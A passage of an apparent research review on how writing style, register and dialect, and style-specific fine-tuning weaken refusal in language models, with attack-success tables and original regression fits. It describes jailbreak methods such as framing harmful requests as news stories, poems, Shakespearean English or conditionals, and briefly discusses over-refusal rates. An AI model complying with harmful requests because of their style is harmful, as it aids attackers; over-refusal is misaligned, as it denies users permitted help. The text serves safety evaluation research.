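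This is good evidence about the form of the unsafe answers, but weaker evidence about their cause. The sample came from the five models and five kinds of harm with the highest ASRs, and it contained no safe answers. If safe answers, such as those that discussed only law or policy, were just as likely to look like newspaper articles, the newspaper style would not explain why the others were harmful.

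This explanation also differs from the usual one, which is that safety training did not cover the style. Wei and colleagues proposed two causes of failure, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. If a model gives harmful details because an article calls for them, the cause is closer to competing objectives.

The main difficulty is that the writer's apparent purpose changes with the register. News requests suggest that the writer wants to inform the public, while chat requests suggest that the writer wants help for themselves or a friend. In one published pair, Grok 4.3 answered the news version, citing the user's "stated goal" of raising awareness, but refused the chat version. The researchers describe the content of the two as identical, but they are different requests to a model that takes purpose into account.

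Purpose and register can vary separately. A reporter could text a colleague, "doing a piece on breakfast, how long do cafes boil their eggs??", and a cook could ask for personal help in newspaper prose. BanglaSafe has only two of the four combinations, a reporting purpose in news prose and a personal purpose in chat. A test with all four would show how much of the 17 points comes from purpose and how much from register.

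Requests in official Bengali, which combine an official purpose with formal language, had an ASR 6.8 points below that of matched requests in news prose and 9.8 points above that of matched requests in chat. These differences may partly reflect vocabulary, since the official requests contained the most English, with a median of 18.1% of letters in Latin script, compared with 7.9% in chat and 2.9% in news prose. Official requests with more English tended to draw unsafe answers more often (a rank correlation of 0.249, against 0.077 in news prose). A lack of Bengali safety training does not easily explain this, since safety data are mostly in English. However, the English words were often technical terms, so requests with more of them may also have been more specific.

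### Who wrote the requests and who judged the answers

The ASR was 56.9% for the machine-drafted requests and 47.6% for the hand-written ones, with partly harmful answers counted as successes. Islam and colleagues report these rates for all five conditions together but don't give the gap between news prose and chat for each group. The main result might therefore be smaller or larger for hand-written requests. Only 60 of the 174 news requests and 76 of the 190 chat requests are hand-written, so an estimate from them alone would be much less precise.

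The size of the gap also depends on the judge. Two people who independently labelled 300 answers agreed only moderately on whether an answer was unsafe (a kappa of 0.586) and poorly on which of the four labels it deserved (0.286). The judge's agreement with these two people on the first question was 0.666 and 0.557. Under its instructions, the judge must label an answer in the form of an article partly harmful if it names tactics or channels, instead of treating it as a discussion of policy. The rule is reasonable, but it applies most often to news prose, where it can only raise the ASR.

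Results from other judges were mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro relabelled all the answers and found an overall ASR of 50.0%, close to the original 53.6%. OpenAI's safety classifier gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 74.4% of answers to news requests and 53.3% of answers to chat requests, a slightly larger gap than the original judge's. Llama Guard 4 flagged 22.4% and 20.1%, a gap of only 2.3 percentage points. But its labels agreed with the original judge's barely more often than chance, and it seems to flag only more serious harm.

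Newspapers explain how frauds and trafficking rings work, and 57% of BanglaSafe's requests refer to a specific, publicly reported case. Some partly harmful answers may therefore contain little that a reader couldn't find in the press. BanglaSafe has no harmless requests in the same registers, so it does not measure over-refusal, such as a model refusing to help a real reporter write about crime.

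### Searching safety datasets for local terms

Islam and colleagues looked for a coverage gap in the twelve English safety datasets by searching each one for 20 terms connected with harm in Bangladesh. These included *yaba*, pills that contain methamphetamine, and *hundi*, an informal way of sending money abroad. Of the 240 searches, 239 found nothing. The one hit was the word "dowry", without any reference to Bangladesh. General English terms were common, with 290 occurrences of "methamphetamine" and 177 of "money laundering". The datasets mentioned Bangladesh twice and India 85 times.

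The search shows that these datasets cover the kinds of harm but not the local words for them. Most of the twelve are tests, not training data, though the two that developers can use for training, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, contain about 65% of the 80,587 requests. It is unknown how closely they resemble the private data used to train commercial models. A search of English datasets also can't show whether a model has had safety training in Bengali.

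Even if the training data contained none of these terms, that would not explain the main result, a 17-point gap between news prose and chat, because both use the same local words. The missing terms might raise the ASR in both registers, and the researchers suggest that the two causes work together, but they acknowledge that the search does not establish causality. One could test this by replacing the local terms with international ones and checking whether the models refuse more often.

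### Formality without a change of purpose

Arabic is the textbook case of diglossia, and tests in Arabic have changed the variety of the language without also adding a character to the prompt, such as a reporter or a friend in need. In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) put 8,270 harmful requests into Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, and had Gemini 3.5 Flash translate each into five regional varieties. They tested three models made for Arabic. The ASRs below weight eleven kinds of harm equally and count answers that the judge model called controversial as unsafe.

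| Model | ASR in standard Arabic | Average ASR in regional varieties | Change in points, by variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 7.4% | 6.6% | −1.6 to +0.9 |
| Fanar 2 | 11.4% | 12.9% | +1.1 to +2.2 |
| Karnak 1 | 21.5% | 25.4% | +2.6 to +5.1 |

The changes are small, and two of the three models gave more unsafe answers in the colloquial varieties, the opposite of the Bengali result. ALLaM 2's average change is too small to distinguish from zero. A native speaker checked the translations of only 120 requests, all in Egyptian Arabic, so some of the differences could come from translation.

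Two smaller studies also found little effect from the language variety alone. *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026) put 500 harmful requests in Arabic dialects to seven models, and 0.2% to 4.6% of the answers were unsafe. It did not test the same requests in standard Arabic, and its judge agreed only moderately with a human annotator (a kappa of 0.44). *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (Xu, 2026) found ASRs of 0% to 8% on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner for 50 requests that were only translated into classical Chinese, Shanghainese or Cantonese.

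These results make it less likely that formal or colloquial language alone produced the 17 points in Bengali, and more likely that the news framing and its purpose contributed a large part. The comparison is indirect because the studies differ in language, models, requests and judges. Standard Arabic also differs from news prose, which has its own conventions about what a report should contain.

### Slang, technical terms and dialects in English

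The broadest English comparison is from 2024 and is now mainly of historical interest. Xie and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, on SORRY-Bench's reworded requests. On average, the models complied with about 36% of the original commands. The table shows the percentage-point change in this share for five changes of wording.

| Rewritten version | Average change | Range over eight models | GPT-4o |
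|---|---|---|---|
| Question instead of command | −4 | −13 to +2 | +2 |
| Slang | +1 | −11 to +12 | +12 |
| Uncommon dialects | +5 | −4 to +14 | +14 |
| Technical terms | +14 | +8 to +19 | +19 |
| Misspellings | +3 | −2 to +12 | +5 |

Technical terms were the only change that made every model comply more often. They also make a request sound more professional and may replace plainly incriminating words, so this result fits the evidence from poems that vocabulary matters. Slang made GPT-4o less safe and Mistral 7B safer, which the average of +1 hides. Differences of two or three points could be due to chance, since each version has 440 requests and the models' answers were partly random.

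Xie and colleagues also tested five versions that added a persuasive argument, such as an appeal to authority. These raised GPT-4o's compliance rate by 52 to 65 points, several times as much as any change in the table. In that model at least, giving a reason to comply was much more effective than changing the style. This makes it a serious problem for BanglaSafe's main comparison that its news and chat requests have different purposes.

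More recent work on English dialects provides little evidence about harmful requests. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reports a "dialect jailbreak" in African American English and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. But the study asked models to complete 2,219 harmless sentence openings from Wikipedia, and only the instruction was in dialect. Of the two models tested, only Gemma 3 12B failed to comply. Of its 1,743 failures, 38 were explicit refusals and the rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt.

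The large drop in refusals and evasions in their main comparison is also relative to requests in which the user states an identity, such as being Black, and not to standard English. Without a stated identity, the model evaded the task 116 times in African American English, 95 times in standard English and 16 times in Singlish. African American English therefore did not make the model more compliant than standard English did. Singlish did, but the tasks were harmless, so this is an improvement and not a jailbreak.

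Dialect can also affect the accuracy of the filters that developers use alongside a model. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested filters for image generators with 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless requests, each written in standard English and five dialects. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 30.0% of the harmful requests in standard English. The rate was 3.1 percentage points lower in African American English and 4.6 points lower in Jamaican English. Another filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless requests in standard English and 43.8% in Chicano English, which many Mexican Americans speak.

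To test whether the filters were reacting to any unusual text, Kim and colleagues added typing errors to the standard requests until they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, according to a numerical measure of similarity. The errors did not have the same effect, so the filters were sensitive to features of the dialects themselves. However, GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect versions and may have exaggerated those features. The researchers also tested the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 with and without safeguards, and found that the generator itself was largely insensitive to dialect. These experiments did not measure refusal in chat models, which may handle a dialect reliably even if a filter in front of them fails, or fail where the filter works.

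### Style earlier in a conversation

All these tests change the request or the instruction that comes with it. In a conversation, a model also sees how the user wrote earlier messages. In *StabilityBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model simulate earlier messages from different users, then added the original test request word for word. To represent different levels of education, some simulated users wrote in simple words and short sentences and others in formal, precise language. Users were either assertive or hedging and apologetic. They also differed in first language and in whether they had health insurance.

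For safety, the researchers used 100 requests from StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and tested models from the GPT-5, Gemini and Mistral families. They measured how often a model that had handled a request correctly on its own no longer did so after the simulated conversation:

degradation rate = requests handled correctly alone but not after the conversation ÷ requests handled correctly alone

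The rate was between 2.5% and 12.5%. This range includes the effects of first language and insurance, so it does not measure register alone. Kondrup and colleagues also say that further work is needed to establish whether some styles have a stronger effect than others.

The degradation rate has a weakness as a measure of style, because it counts changes in only one direction and the models' answers were partly random. Suppose a model handles each request correctly 95% of the time, whatever comes before it. If someone runs the same test twice, the model will fail on about 5% of the requests it handled correctly the first time, giving a degradation rate of 5%, well within the reported range. Averaging over five runs, as the researchers did, makes the estimate steadier but does not remove this effect. They report no rate for repeating the original requests, which would have served as a baseline.

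An automatic check of whether the altered tests preserved the original task raised further doubt. Only 35% of the StrongREJECT items passed, compared with more than 90% in the researchers' other three sets, which covered mathematics and health. The low figure is surprising because the final request does not change. The researchers found that GPT-4o mini, the model doing the check, had sometimes refused to compare the requests because they were harmful.

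## Whether ordinary refusal rates predict refusal under a shift

Developers test refusal mostly on plain requests. In image recognition, a model's accuracy on the usual test photographs predicted its accuracy on new ones very closely. If the attack success rate (ASR) on plain requests predicted the ASR in verse or news prose equally well, a plain test would be enough to rank models for both. No published work seems to fit this relationship for refusal, but the poetry study and BanglaSafe both report the figures needed for each model. The fits below are original calculations from those published percentages, not results from the papers.

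### A line from prose to verse

Bisconti and colleagues give each of their 25 models an ASR for 1,200 requests in prose and another for the same requests in verse. Effective robustness, the gap between a model's result under a shift and the result its ordinary performance predicts, then takes four steps:

1. Convert each ASR to a logit.
2. Fit a straight line by least squares, with prose on the horizontal axis and verse on the vertical.
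3. Convert the line's predictions back to percentages.
4. Subtract the actual ASR in verse from the predicted one, so that a positive result means the model was safer than predicted.

The fitted line is

logit(verse ASR) = 3.26 + 1.39 × logit(prose ASR)

with an *R*² of 0.66. Using the share of safe answers instead of the ASR would reverse the sign of every logit but leave the slope and the *R*² unchanged.

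Qwen3-Max, for example, had an ASR of 2.93% in prose, which is a logit of −3.50. The line gives a logit of about −1.6 for verse, which is an ASR of about 17%. The actual ASR was 55%, so its effective robustness is about −39 points.

| Developer | Model | Prose ASR | Verse ASR, predicted | Verse ASR, actual | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen3-Max | 2.9% | 16.6% | 55.4% | −38.9 |
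| Qwen | Qwen3-32B | 9.7% | 53.6% | 69.1% | −15.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 7.5% | 44.1% | 71.9% | −27.9 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8.8% | 50.1% | 76.7% | −26.7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 13.3% | 65.6% | 67.6% | −2.0 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | 6.8% | 40.4% | 64.7% | −24.3 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 Thinking | 5.3% | 31.9% | 39.0% | −7.2 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.8% | 45.4% | 65.8% | −20.4 |
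| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8.7% | 49.4% | 64.8% | −15.3 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.2% | 55.5% | 66.7% | −11.3 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1% | 30.9% | 43.4% | −12.5 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout | 11.5% | 60.3% | 49.6% | +10.7 |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | 0.8% | 3.2% | 8.9% | −5.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 1.1% | 4.7% | 6.1% | −1.4 |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-20b | 3.9% | 22.9% | 23.3% | −0.3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 nano | 0.8% | 3.2% | 1.5% | +1.7 |
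| OpenAI | GPT-5 mini | 2.2% | 11.4% | 3.7% | +7.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 10.7% | 9.7% | +1.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.0% | 10.4% | 5.5% | +4.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3% | 12.1% | 0.6% | +11.5 |
| Mistral AI | Magistral Medium | 22.9% | 82.7% | 77.2% | +5.5 |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Large | 20.8% | 80.1% | 69.4% | +10.7 |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Small 3.2 | 22.0% | 81.6% | 65.5% | +16.2 |
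| xAI | Grok 4 Fast | 7.8% | 45.6% | 35.6% | +10.1 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 16.0% | 72.1% | 34.4% | +37.7 |

The fit, with an *R*² of 0.66, is much looser than those Taori and colleagues found for new photographs, where *r*² was between 0.83 and 1.00. If the line predicted an ASR of 50% for a new model, the actual figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 91%. By a rough estimate, chance variation from testing only 1,200 requests accounts for about 6% of the scatter, so nearly all of it reflects real differences between models or in how the judges scored them.

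### Developers and the two groups of models

All ten models from Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Google did worse in verse than the line predicts, while all eight from Anthropic, Mistral AI and xAI did better. Models from OpenAI and Meta fell on both sides of the line. Mistral AI's models gave unsafe answers to more than 65% of the poems, but the line predicts an even higher rate because they were already so unsafe in prose.

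Bisconti and colleagues thought that a model's developer predicted its vulnerability better than its size or capability did. The developer also predicts a model's attack success rate (ASR) in verse better than its prose ASR does. On the logit scale, the developer alone accounts for 87% of the variation in verse ASR, compared with 66% for prose ASR. Fitting an average for each of the nine developers takes more parameters than fitting a line to the 25 models, but after adjusting for this the figures are still 80% and 64%.

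The line appears to fit well mostly because two groups of models are far apart. The eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic all have an ASR below 4% in prose and below 24% in verse, while the other 17 are all above 34% in verse. *R*² is only 0.07 within the group of eight and 0.11 within the group of 17. The split was made after seeing the results, so these values are not a formal test. A narrow range of scores does not explain the weak fit among the 17, because their odds of an unsafe answer in prose differ tenfold, whereas the standard ImageNet models' odds of a correct label differed only about fourfold.

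A buyer could therefore have used a prose test to predict that GPT-5 would probably be safer in verse than Mistral Large, but the test would have been nearly useless for choosing among the 17 models. For example, Grok 4's attack success rate was more than five times Qwen3-Max's in prose but much lower than Qwen3-Max's in verse.

### How far to trust the line

The figures for the safest models rest on very few failures. An ASR of 0.82% is about ten unsafe answers out of 1,200, and the true rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.5%. Across that range, the line predicts ASRs in verse of between 1% and 7%. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers as unsafe would alone produce about as many failures. gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 nano both had an ASR of 0.82% in prose, but their ASRs in verse were 8.9% and 1.5%.

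Each model's prediction comes from a line fitted to data that include that model. Refitting the line without that model changes the prediction from 17% to 15% for Qwen3-Max, from 72% to 75% for Grok 4 and from 12% to 15% for Claude Haiku 4.5, so this matters little for the largest deviations. Single models do affect the overall fit, however, and *R*² rises to 0.72 without Claude Haiku 4.5.

More basically, the comparison has no reference group like the 78 standard ImageNet models. The line is fitted to 25 finished products, so a score of zero means only that a model is typical of these 25. If every developer had already added poems to its training data, the line would include the benefit and none of the models would appear robust.

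Training data or any filters around the models could explain why one company's models deviate in the same direction. A filter that blocks harmful answers regardless of the request's style would lower the attack success rate for requests in verse without making the model itself refuse more often.

### English and two registers of Bengali

Islam and colleagues report an attack success rate (ASR) for each of their 18 models in every condition of BanglaSafe, counting partly harmful answers as unsafe. The same method gives one line that predicts a model's ASR in Bengali news prose from its ASR in direct English, and another that predicts it from its ASR in Bengali chat.

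| Model | Direct English | Bengali chat | Bengali news, actual | Bengali news, predicted from English | Bengali news, predicted from chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5% | 70.0% | 87.9% | 42% | 89% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18.5% | 68.4% | 90.8% | 46% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 57.8% | 65.3% | 91.4% | 73% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.6% | 62.6% | 84.5% | 72% | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.5% | 14.7% | 37.9% | 31% | 35% |
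| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.6% | 73.2% | 95.4% | 89% | 91% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 93.6% | 70.0% | 97.1% | 92% | 89% |
| Grok 4.3 | 8.1% | 29.5% | 32.8% | 32% | 58% |
| Qwen3-30B | 83.2% | 48.4% | 83.3% | 85% | 76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90.8% | 70.5% | 86.8% | 90% | 89% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.3% | 1.6% | 10.3% | 17% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.0% | 70.5% | 81.0% | 89% | 89% |
| TigerLLM-9B | 89.6% | 65.8% | 79.9% | 89% | 87% |
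| Qwen3-8B | 87.9% | 51.6% | 77.0% | 88% | 78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 32.4% | 29.5% | 38.5% | 58% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.1% | 3.7% | 18.4% | 39% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.4% | 25.3% | 42.5% | 69% | 52% |
| TigerLLM-1B | 22.5% | 4.7% | 4.6% | 50% | 13% |

The line fitted from English results has a slope of 0.62, an intercept of 0.77 and an *R*² of only 0.48. It is wrong by about 45 points for three models. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 4 26B, were much less safe in Bengali news prose than their English results predict. The third, TigerLLM-1B, was much safer. However, Islam and colleagues mark it and Llama 3.2 3B as close to the limit of their abilities, so a low ASR may only mean that they could not give a useful answer. Leaving out these two models lowers *R*² to 0.41.

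The two Gemma generations give the clearest example of ordinary safety improving without a comparable improvement under the shift. In English, the attack success rate fell from 90.8% for Gemma 3 27B to 18.5% for the newer Gemma 4 26B. In Bengali, it rose from 86.8% to 90.8% for news prose and fell only from 70.5% to 68.4% for chat. A developer who looked only at the English results would have concluded that most of the problem was solved.

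A line fits the two Bengali registers much better, with a slope of 1.05, an intercept of 1.23 and an *R*² of 0.86, or 0.80 without the two weakest models. For most models, changing from chat to news prose roughly tripled the odds of an unsafe answer. The largest error is 25 points, for Grok 4.3. The high *R*² again comes partly from the gap between safer and less safe models, since *R*² is only 0.29 among the 11 models with an ASR above 45% in chat.

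A change of register can preserve the ranking of the models fairly well even when it makes nearly all of them less safe. The change from English to Bengali altered the ranking much more. A change of language cannot fully explain a poor fit, because the prose requests and poems in the other dataset were both in English. But verse changes a request more than a change of register usually does.

### Correlations between published safety tests

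Other researchers have compared how different tests rank the same models. Their results show only whether models that are safer on one test tend to be safer on another, because the researchers did not fit lines to refusal rates on matched requests in two styles.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) collected results for 53 models on 56 tests and kept 48 of the tests after checking their quality. Tests of reasoning and knowledge ranked the models fairly consistently, but the correlations between rankings from different refusal tests were often close to zero or negative. This fits the contrast between photographs and refusal, in which ordinary performance is a better guide to performance under a shift when the task is to give a correct answer.

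Some of the disagreement came from the tests' answer formats. One refusal test used multiple-choice questions, and its ranking resembled those of other multiple-choice tests more than those of refusal tests with written answers. In a joint analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject. Desai and colleagues also caution that safety may have several independent parts, in which case weak correlations need not mean that the tests are bad.

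The scoring method can change a model's results even when its answers are identical. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) paired the requests from each of five safety tests with the scoring method from each, and tried all 25 combinations on 13 open models. With one set of requests, the share of answers scored as unsafe ranged from about 12% to 97% depending on the scoring method. Changing the scoring method moved a model's results more than changing the requests did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099), although they call this comparison suggestive because they had few models. A fit like the ones above therefore needs the same scoring method on both axes, which both datasets have.

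Khan and Hadfield-Menell found the same split between easy and hard comparisons as in the verse data. Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest models in every combination, and two models that had been altered to stop refusing stayed among the four least safe. One model in the middle of the ranking moved by nine places. Agreement between tests also depended on the kind of harm. The average rank correlation was 0.84 for fraud and 0.85 for adult content but only 0.29 for privacy. Two tests can therefore rank models differently for safety even when both use plain prose.

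Small samples are a further reason for caution. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), which looked at tests for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), reports a correlation of −0.64 between two safety measures across seven models. This suggested a trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.25 for how reliably a combined safety score separates models, where 1 is perfect. The 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to show whether such a score is useful.

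The fits above are also uncertain. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals for *R*² of about 0.38 to 0.84 for prose and verse, 0.11 to 0.77 for English and Bengali news, and 0.65 to 0.95 for the two Bengali registers. The real uncertainty is larger because models from the same developer are not independent.

### Refusing too much and complying too often

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured over-refusal, the share of harmless requests refused, and harmful compliance, the share of toxic requests that drew unsafe content, in 21 open models. The two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.032, *p* = 0.89). Llama 3 8B refused 11.12% of the harmless requests in one test and complied harmfully with 0.30% of the toxic ones, while a small DeepSeek-R1 model refused 0.26% and complied harmfully with 29.71%. Airavata, a model for Hindi, did badly on both measures, with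 40.70% over-refusal and 11.70% harmful compliance.

This near-zero correlation is between models' behaviour on harmless requests and their behaviour on harmful ones, so it doesn't show whether ordinary refusal predicts refusal under a style shift. Testing that requires fitting a line to models' results on harmful requests in one style and the same requests in another. If every model had exactly the same ASR in verse as in prose, the line would fit perfectly, yet over-refusal and harmful compliance could still be unrelated.

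The result is also uncertain. With 21 models, a correlation of −0.032 is compatible with true values from about −0.46 to +0.41, and Desai and colleagues found instead that models which refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The studies may conflict partly because they scored answers differently. Al Hasan and Biswas counted both refusals and harmless answers to toxic requests as safe, whereas many of the tests Desai and colleagues used counted only refusals as successes.

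Over-refusal still matters for interpreting effective robustness, because a model that refused every poem would score well above average on that measure. Neither dataset can be used to detect such over-refusal without harmless requests in the same styles.

Al Hasan and Biswas also found that both rates varied less within a model family than between families, which agrees with the grouping by developer in the verse data. Their statistical test was inconclusive because each family had only a few generations. The difference between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 in English shows that behaviour can also change sharply within a family.

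### What carries over from images

Models that are much safer on plain requests also tend to be safer in verse or in another register. This matches the general direction of the image finding, but the relationship is mostly less precise. Ordinary ASR separated the safest models from the rest, but it predicted ASR on verse poorly within either group and did not predict Google's failures in Bengali at all. Only the comparison between two registers of one language showed a fit nearly as close as in the image results, and that fit was weaker among the less safe models.

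A fairer test of the image finding would create the missing reference group by training many copies of one open model on different amounts of the same plain refusal data. Researchers could then measure how often each copy refuses requests in prose and in verse. Half-trained image classifiers lay on the same line as finished ones. If the copies also lay on a single line, researchers could add poems to the refusal data of some copies to see whether a different kind of data moves a model off the line, as it did for CLIP.

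## How fine-tuning ties a style to harmlessness

Most tests of style compare finished models, so they can show that a style weakens refusal but not why. One possible cause is fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. If nearly all the examples in one style are harmless, the model may learn to answer any request in that style. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) tested this by fine-tuning copies of one model on the same tasks in different styles.

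### Style patterns in existing safety tests

Many requests in safety tests already specify a style for the answer. "Create a list of ways to boil an egg" has a core, boiling an egg, and an instruction about the form of the answer. Xiao and colleagues call the added wording a style pattern, and the rise in the attack success rate (ASR) that comes with it ASR inflation:

ASR inflation = ASR of the full requests − ASR of the same requests without the style pattern

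The researchers had GPT-4o cut requests from seven publicly available safety tests down to their core, using only words from the original. They dropped the roughly 4% that had no separate style pattern, which left 2,134 requests in two versions each. They then gave both versions to 36 models released between 2023 and early 2025.

The full requests had a higher attack success rate in 32 of the 36 models. The increase was largest in Mistral's models, while the Llama and Gemma models showed little increase or even a decrease. Neither model size nor release date correlated significantly with the increase.

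In a smaller test, Xiao and colleagues measured the effect of individual styles by adding six style patterns to each of 50 hand-picked harmful requests.

| Style of answer requested | Average change in ASR over 36 models, in points |
|---|---|
| List | +1.5 |
| Computer code | +3.5 |
| Legal document | +5.1 |
| Poem | +10.2 |
| News story | +13.4 |
| Shakespearean English | +28.7 |

The averages don't show the large differences between models. Asking for Shakespearean English raised the ASR in 31 of the 36 models, but asking for a legal document raised it in only 16.

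Removing a style pattern can also make a request less clear. With "Boil an egg", it is unclear what the user wants, so a model may give a vague, harmless reply. This could explain some of the inflation in the main test. It probably explains little of the effect of Shakespearean English, because asking for a list also turns a fragment into a clear request but raised the ASR by only 1.5 points.

Models that attended more to the style pattern than to the harmful core tended to show more inflation, with a rank correlation of 0.456. Longer style patterns also had slightly more effect, but with a correlation of 0.129, length accounted for less than 2% of the variation between requests.

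Because the fine-tuning data for the OLMo models are public, Xiao and colleagues could compare the style patterns with them. Patterns that led to unsafe answers shared more word pairs with the data than patterns that did not. This suggests that familiar styles weaken refusal, but common wording may simply be easier for a model to follow.

### Fine-tuning on lists and poems

To test the cause directly, Xiao and colleagues took 1,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public fine-tuning set, and reduced each to its core request. They then wrote several versions of the set, including one where every instruction asked for a list and one where every instruction asked for a poem, and used GPT-4o to write the answers.

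The researchers mixed each styled version with the plain one so that 0%, 50% or 100% of the instructions had the style, and fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each mix. The tasks were the same in every mix. They then tested each copy on six versions of the 2,134 harmful requests: the original wording, the plain core, and four that asked for a list or a poem, with the style pattern at the beginning or the end.

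Fine-tuning raised the attack success rate in every test style, although all the training examples were harmless. The rise was much larger when the test style matched the training style. Mixing in plain instructions removed most of this extra rise. Every mix had 1,000 instructions, so the 50% mix also had half as many styled ones, and the experiment does not separate the effect of their share from the effect of their number. Moving the style pattern from the beginning to the end made little difference. Fine-tuning on news stories or legal documents also had its largest effect in the matching style.

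If fine-tuning only made a model more willing to answer in general, the ASR should rise by similar amounts in all styles. The extra rise in the matching style is therefore the important quantity:

style-specific rise = rise in the training style − rise in other styles

Suppose fine-tuning on poems raises the attack success rate (ASR) from 10% to 45% for harmful requests for poems, and from 5% to 12% for plain harmful requests. About 7 of the 35 points for poems reflect a general loss of refusal, and the other 28 are specific to poems. If a copy of the model trained on the same tasks, but with the answers written as lists, shows its extra rise on requests for lists instead, the topics and the amount of training cannot explain the 28 points.

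Xiao and colleagues also checked whether the model had only memorised an opening phrase. Fine-tuning on lists still greatly increased the ASR for harmful requests that asked for a list in different words. It raised the ASR considerably less for requests that shared the opening wording but did not ask for a list. The model had therefore learned to respond to the kind of answer requested, not just to particular words.

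### What else could explain the rise

Part of the rise in ASR does not depend on a shared style. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, also substantially weakened refusal in two models. According to *DataShield* (2026), harmless examples differ in how much they push a model towards compliance, and researchers can measure this before fine-tuning. Training on lists may be an example of this general effect, since it raised the ASR more overall than training on the other styles did, and part of that rise occurred on requests that did not ask for a list.

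After fine-tuning on 10,000 instructions in the style of legal documents, Llama 3.1 8B had an ASR 52.3 points higher on the original harmful requests and 56.3 points higher on average over six styles, which looks like a general collapse of refusal. After fine-tuning on news stories, the rises were only 0.8 and 1.6 points. But elsewhere Xiao and colleagues report a rise of 34.2 points on requests for news stories, which alone would add 5.7 points to an average over six styles. Either the ASR in other styles fell enough to offset this, or one of the figures is wrong.

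The extra rise in the matching style could also come from the way answers begin. A model trained on poems learns to open with a line of verse, which makes a refusal less likely. One defence, which restricts how much fine-tuning can change the first words of an answer, limited the rise in ASR on poems to 0.6 points, compared with 39.4 without it. Without the defence, the model may have learned to start writing a poem whenever someone asks for one, without treating the request as a sign of harmlessness. However, the restricted model also improved less at writing in the style, so the smaller rise may only mean that it learned less from the fine-tuning.

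Greater skill could also contribute to a higher attack success rate (ASR). A model trained to write poems may produce more detailed ones, and a judge may label these unsafe even though it labelled the model's earlier, vaguer attempts safe. The ASR alone is not enough to rule this out.

There is independent evidence that fine-tuning can create such links. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on simple facts, giving each kind of fact its own sentence pattern. The 13-billion-parameter model was 94% accurate with the usual pattern but only 40% accurate with a pattern from another kind of fact. When the researchers kept the usual pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, the model still gave the original answer 93% of the time.

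In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) found that refusal also depends on the sentence form of a request. They put the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench into eight forms, including commands, statements, questions and conditionals ("If someone wanted a soft egg, how long would they boil it?"). All 16 models they tested were most vulnerable to conditionals. With ten tries per request, the attack success rate was 15 to 71 percentage points higher for conditionals than for commands.

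They then strengthened an internal feature of Gemma 2 2B associated with commands. This made the model refuse every harmful request that it had answered in a form other than a command, whereas strengthening random features led to refusal only 18% of the time. Strengthening the command feature also made the model refuse about half to two thirds of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests that it had answered before. Suppressing the feature had a much weaker effect, leading to harmful answers to only 8% of the commands. Both the form and the content of a request therefore affect whether this model refuses.

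### Safety examples in the matching style

Xiao and colleagues' defence, SafeStyle, adds a few safety examples to the fine-tuning data. Each pairs a harmful request with a refusal and has the same style as the rest of the data. In the main test, the researchers used 50 of them with 10,000 harmless instructions, or about one in 200. The table shows by how many points fine-tuning changed Llama 3.1 8B's ASR on harmful requests in the training style.

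| Defence | List | Poem | News | Legal | Shakespeare | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +28.0 | +39.4 | +34.2 | +56.7 | +13.2 | +36.0 |
| Safety examples in their original wording | −3.2 | +16.6 | +4.5 | +9.6 | −6.9 | −1.7 |
| Safety examples reworded to resemble the fine-tuning data | −2.2 | +22.4 | +7.3 | +8.6 | −4.9 | −2.4 |
| Safety instructions added when the model is used | +2.0 | +11.2 | +17.2 | +31.0 | −26.8 | −4.0 |
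| Safety-related layers left unchanged | +15.5 | +25.3 | +26.2 | +31.8 | −13.6 | +24.9 |
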